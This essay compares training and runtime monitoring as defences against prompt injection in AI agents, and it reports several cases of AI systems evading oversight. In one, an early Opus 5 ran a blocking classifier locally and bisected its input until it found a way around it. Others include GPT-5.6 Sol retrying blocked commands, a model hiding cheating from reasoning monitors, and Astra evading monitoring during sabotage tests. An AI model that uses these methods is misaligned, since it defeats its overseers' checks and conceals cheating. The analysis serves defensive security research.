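Customers get a fix made through training only when they switch to the new model. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the one for Opus 5 in July, so the improvement in the table took about two months to arrive. The improved safeguards in Claude for Chrome, by contrast, worked on Sonnet 4 without retraining. Training and testing a new classifier still takes longer than changing a simple rule.

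An older model can also handle requests sent to a newer one. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. This keeps the more capable model away from possible misuse, but in the coding test, injected instructions succeeded against Opus 4.8 over twelve times as often as against Opus 5. A security engineer who asks Opus 5.5 to examine hostile code may therefore get a model that the code can hijack more easily. Probes would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

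Training alone does not alert the operator when an attack succeeds. It often gives no alert when an attack fails either, because the model ignores the malicious instruction and finishes the task. A monitor that inspects incoming text can record the attempt in both cases. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest logging the source and a hash of each retrieved passage, and checking tool results for content that does not belong. If a field that should contain only "true" or "false" contains a sentence, an investigator can use the record to identify the tool that returned it.

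Too much training of this kind can make a model ignore instructions it should follow. A user who tells a programming agent to build a project usually wants it to follow the build instructions in the README. If the model treats them as an attack, the task fails without an alert to show the cause. Developers try to prevent this by including harmless instructions in the training data, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2024.

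Monitoring has more visible drawbacks. OpenAI monitors outside customers' use of Astra whenever it involves tools, which it says comes at a "significant compute cost". False alarms also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses. Those classifiers look for dangerous cyber requests by users, so their error rate is weak evidence about the safeguards against injection.

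Anthropic reports how many attacks succeeded against the injection safeguards, but not how much harmless work the safeguards delayed or blocked. A classifier that refused every tool call would also score zero successful attacks in the browser test. Anthropic could measure the effect on harmless work by running the same 129 scenarios with the attacks removed and reporting how many tasks the agent completed with and without auto mode.

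### Which layer to rely on

Training protects every copy of a model, including those in products whose operators record nothing. It can stop an attack before it does any damage. Runtime monitoring also works better if the model accepts the monitor's decisions. In OpenAI's tests with auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried to get around one.

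During Anthropic's own use of an early version of Opus 5, a classifier wrongly blocked one of the model's proposed code changes. The model ran the classifier locally and split its input into smaller and smaller parts until it found what had triggered the block, then worked around it. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent could use the same method. A monitor gives much weaker protection if the agent can run and study it.

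The case for relying on training is weaker when attackers can practice on the system beforehand. Anthropic argues that real attackers do not know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is a good argument for a company's internal agent, but a weaker one for a browser extension, which attackers can install and test privately until an attack works. They can also practice against the extension's built-in safeguards, but not against a company's private rules about who may receive its data.

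By contrast, Zhang and colleagues argue that monitoring matters more for trustworthy deployment than further improvements to the model. They reason that all complex software has defects, and that language models can't have the formal guarantees available for some other programs because their output varies. Operators should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and prepare to detect and investigate them. Security expert Bruce Schneier also considers prevention impossible in general, but he credits developers with getting much better at blocking specific cases (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

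Another argument for monitoring is that agents change after their developers test them, as they accumulate memories, connect to new services and receive updates. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems and found only 14 mainly about whether test results remain valid over time. That count does not measure how often agents deteriorate. Still, a system card describes a model in test environments that its developer chose, and a company's own agent may behave differently after six months of use.

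These arguments show that training alone is not enough, but not that monitoring should come first. A monitor built from a language model can vary in its output, just like the model it watches. People can also dismiss its correct alarms, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. A weakly trained model also leaves more attacks for the monitor to catch. At the browser rates, about 315 of every 1,000 attacks on Opus 4.8 would depend on the safeguards, compared with 37 on Opus 5.

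A company that rents a model can only choose a resistant one, limit what the agent may do and monitor the rest. A developer can invest in both layers, training and safeguards, and Anthropic's results suggest deciding where to invest separately for each setting. The new model brought the larger improvement in coding, while auto mode brought the larger one in the browser. For irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file, the 0.18% of attacks that still succeeded in coding with both layers may be too many. A fixed limit on recipients would then be safer than strengthening either layer further.

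### How recorded attacks become training data

A monitor can also help improve the model it watches. Suppose it stops the Berlin agent from sending the passport scan. The record then contains the employee's request, the web page with the hidden instruction and the blocked email. Before using this record for training, the developer must confirm that it was an attack and remove the employee's private data. The request and the page then become the input, and an ordinary booking becomes the target output. An attacking model can rewrite the hidden instruction in hundreds of ways so that the trained model does not just memorise one wording.

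The developer should keep some attacks out of training to test whether the model also resists attacks it wasn't trained on. New wordings of the same attack are a weak test because they share its basic idea. OpenAI tested its model against jailbreaks, which are user prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals, and took half of the test prompts from an attacking model that it had not used for training. OpenAI also reruns old attacks on new models, in case later training has undone an earlier fix.

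Such records are often incomplete. Claude Code's default export would lack both the page and the email's recipient, so a developer could not rebuild the attack from it. Companies may also refuse to share full records with a model's developer because the records contain customer data. A company could instead rebuild the attack with invented names and documents, as long as it checks that the rebuilt version still works against the model.

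Records of caught attacks are also a biased sample, because they omit the attacks the monitor missed. In the earlier example, 20 attacks fool the model, and the monitor catches 18 of them and misses 2. If the developer trains on the 18 and the new model resists 15 of them, 5 attacks still fool it, of which the monitor catches 3 and misses the same 2 as before. The model's own failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, but the share of these failures that the monitor catches falls from 90% to 60%, so the same number of attacks succeed.

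The new model would look four times as safe in a test without safeguards, but a customer who uses it with the monitor would be no safer. In practice, the training would probably also help somewhat against attacks the monitor misses. To find those attacks, developers need sources that do not depend on the monitor, such as user complaints, random reviews of unflagged sessions and outside testers.

### Why OpenAI's graders do not see the reasoning

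OpenAI deliberately leaves the model's reasoning text out of this feedback by not showing it to the automated graders used in reinforcement learning. These graders score each of the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader lowered the score whenever the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, the model could earn a better score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

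OpenAI researchers observed the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised reasoning that revealed cheating on programming tasks, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. The penalty thus made the model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Anthropic (2025) reported that it had avoided training on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5.

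Reasoning text can become less informative even when it is kept from graders. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a monitor that worked well on Sol's reasoning may miss more on Astra's.

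A developer can also recreate the pressure by accident. Suppose a monitor finds cheating by reading the reasoning, and the developer then penalises the model only in the sessions it flagged. Even if the grader never reads the reasoning, the model is not penalised when it cheats without mentioning it, so training still favours concealment. It would be safer to turn the flagged sessions into new test tasks and penalise cheating wherever the actions reveal it, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.
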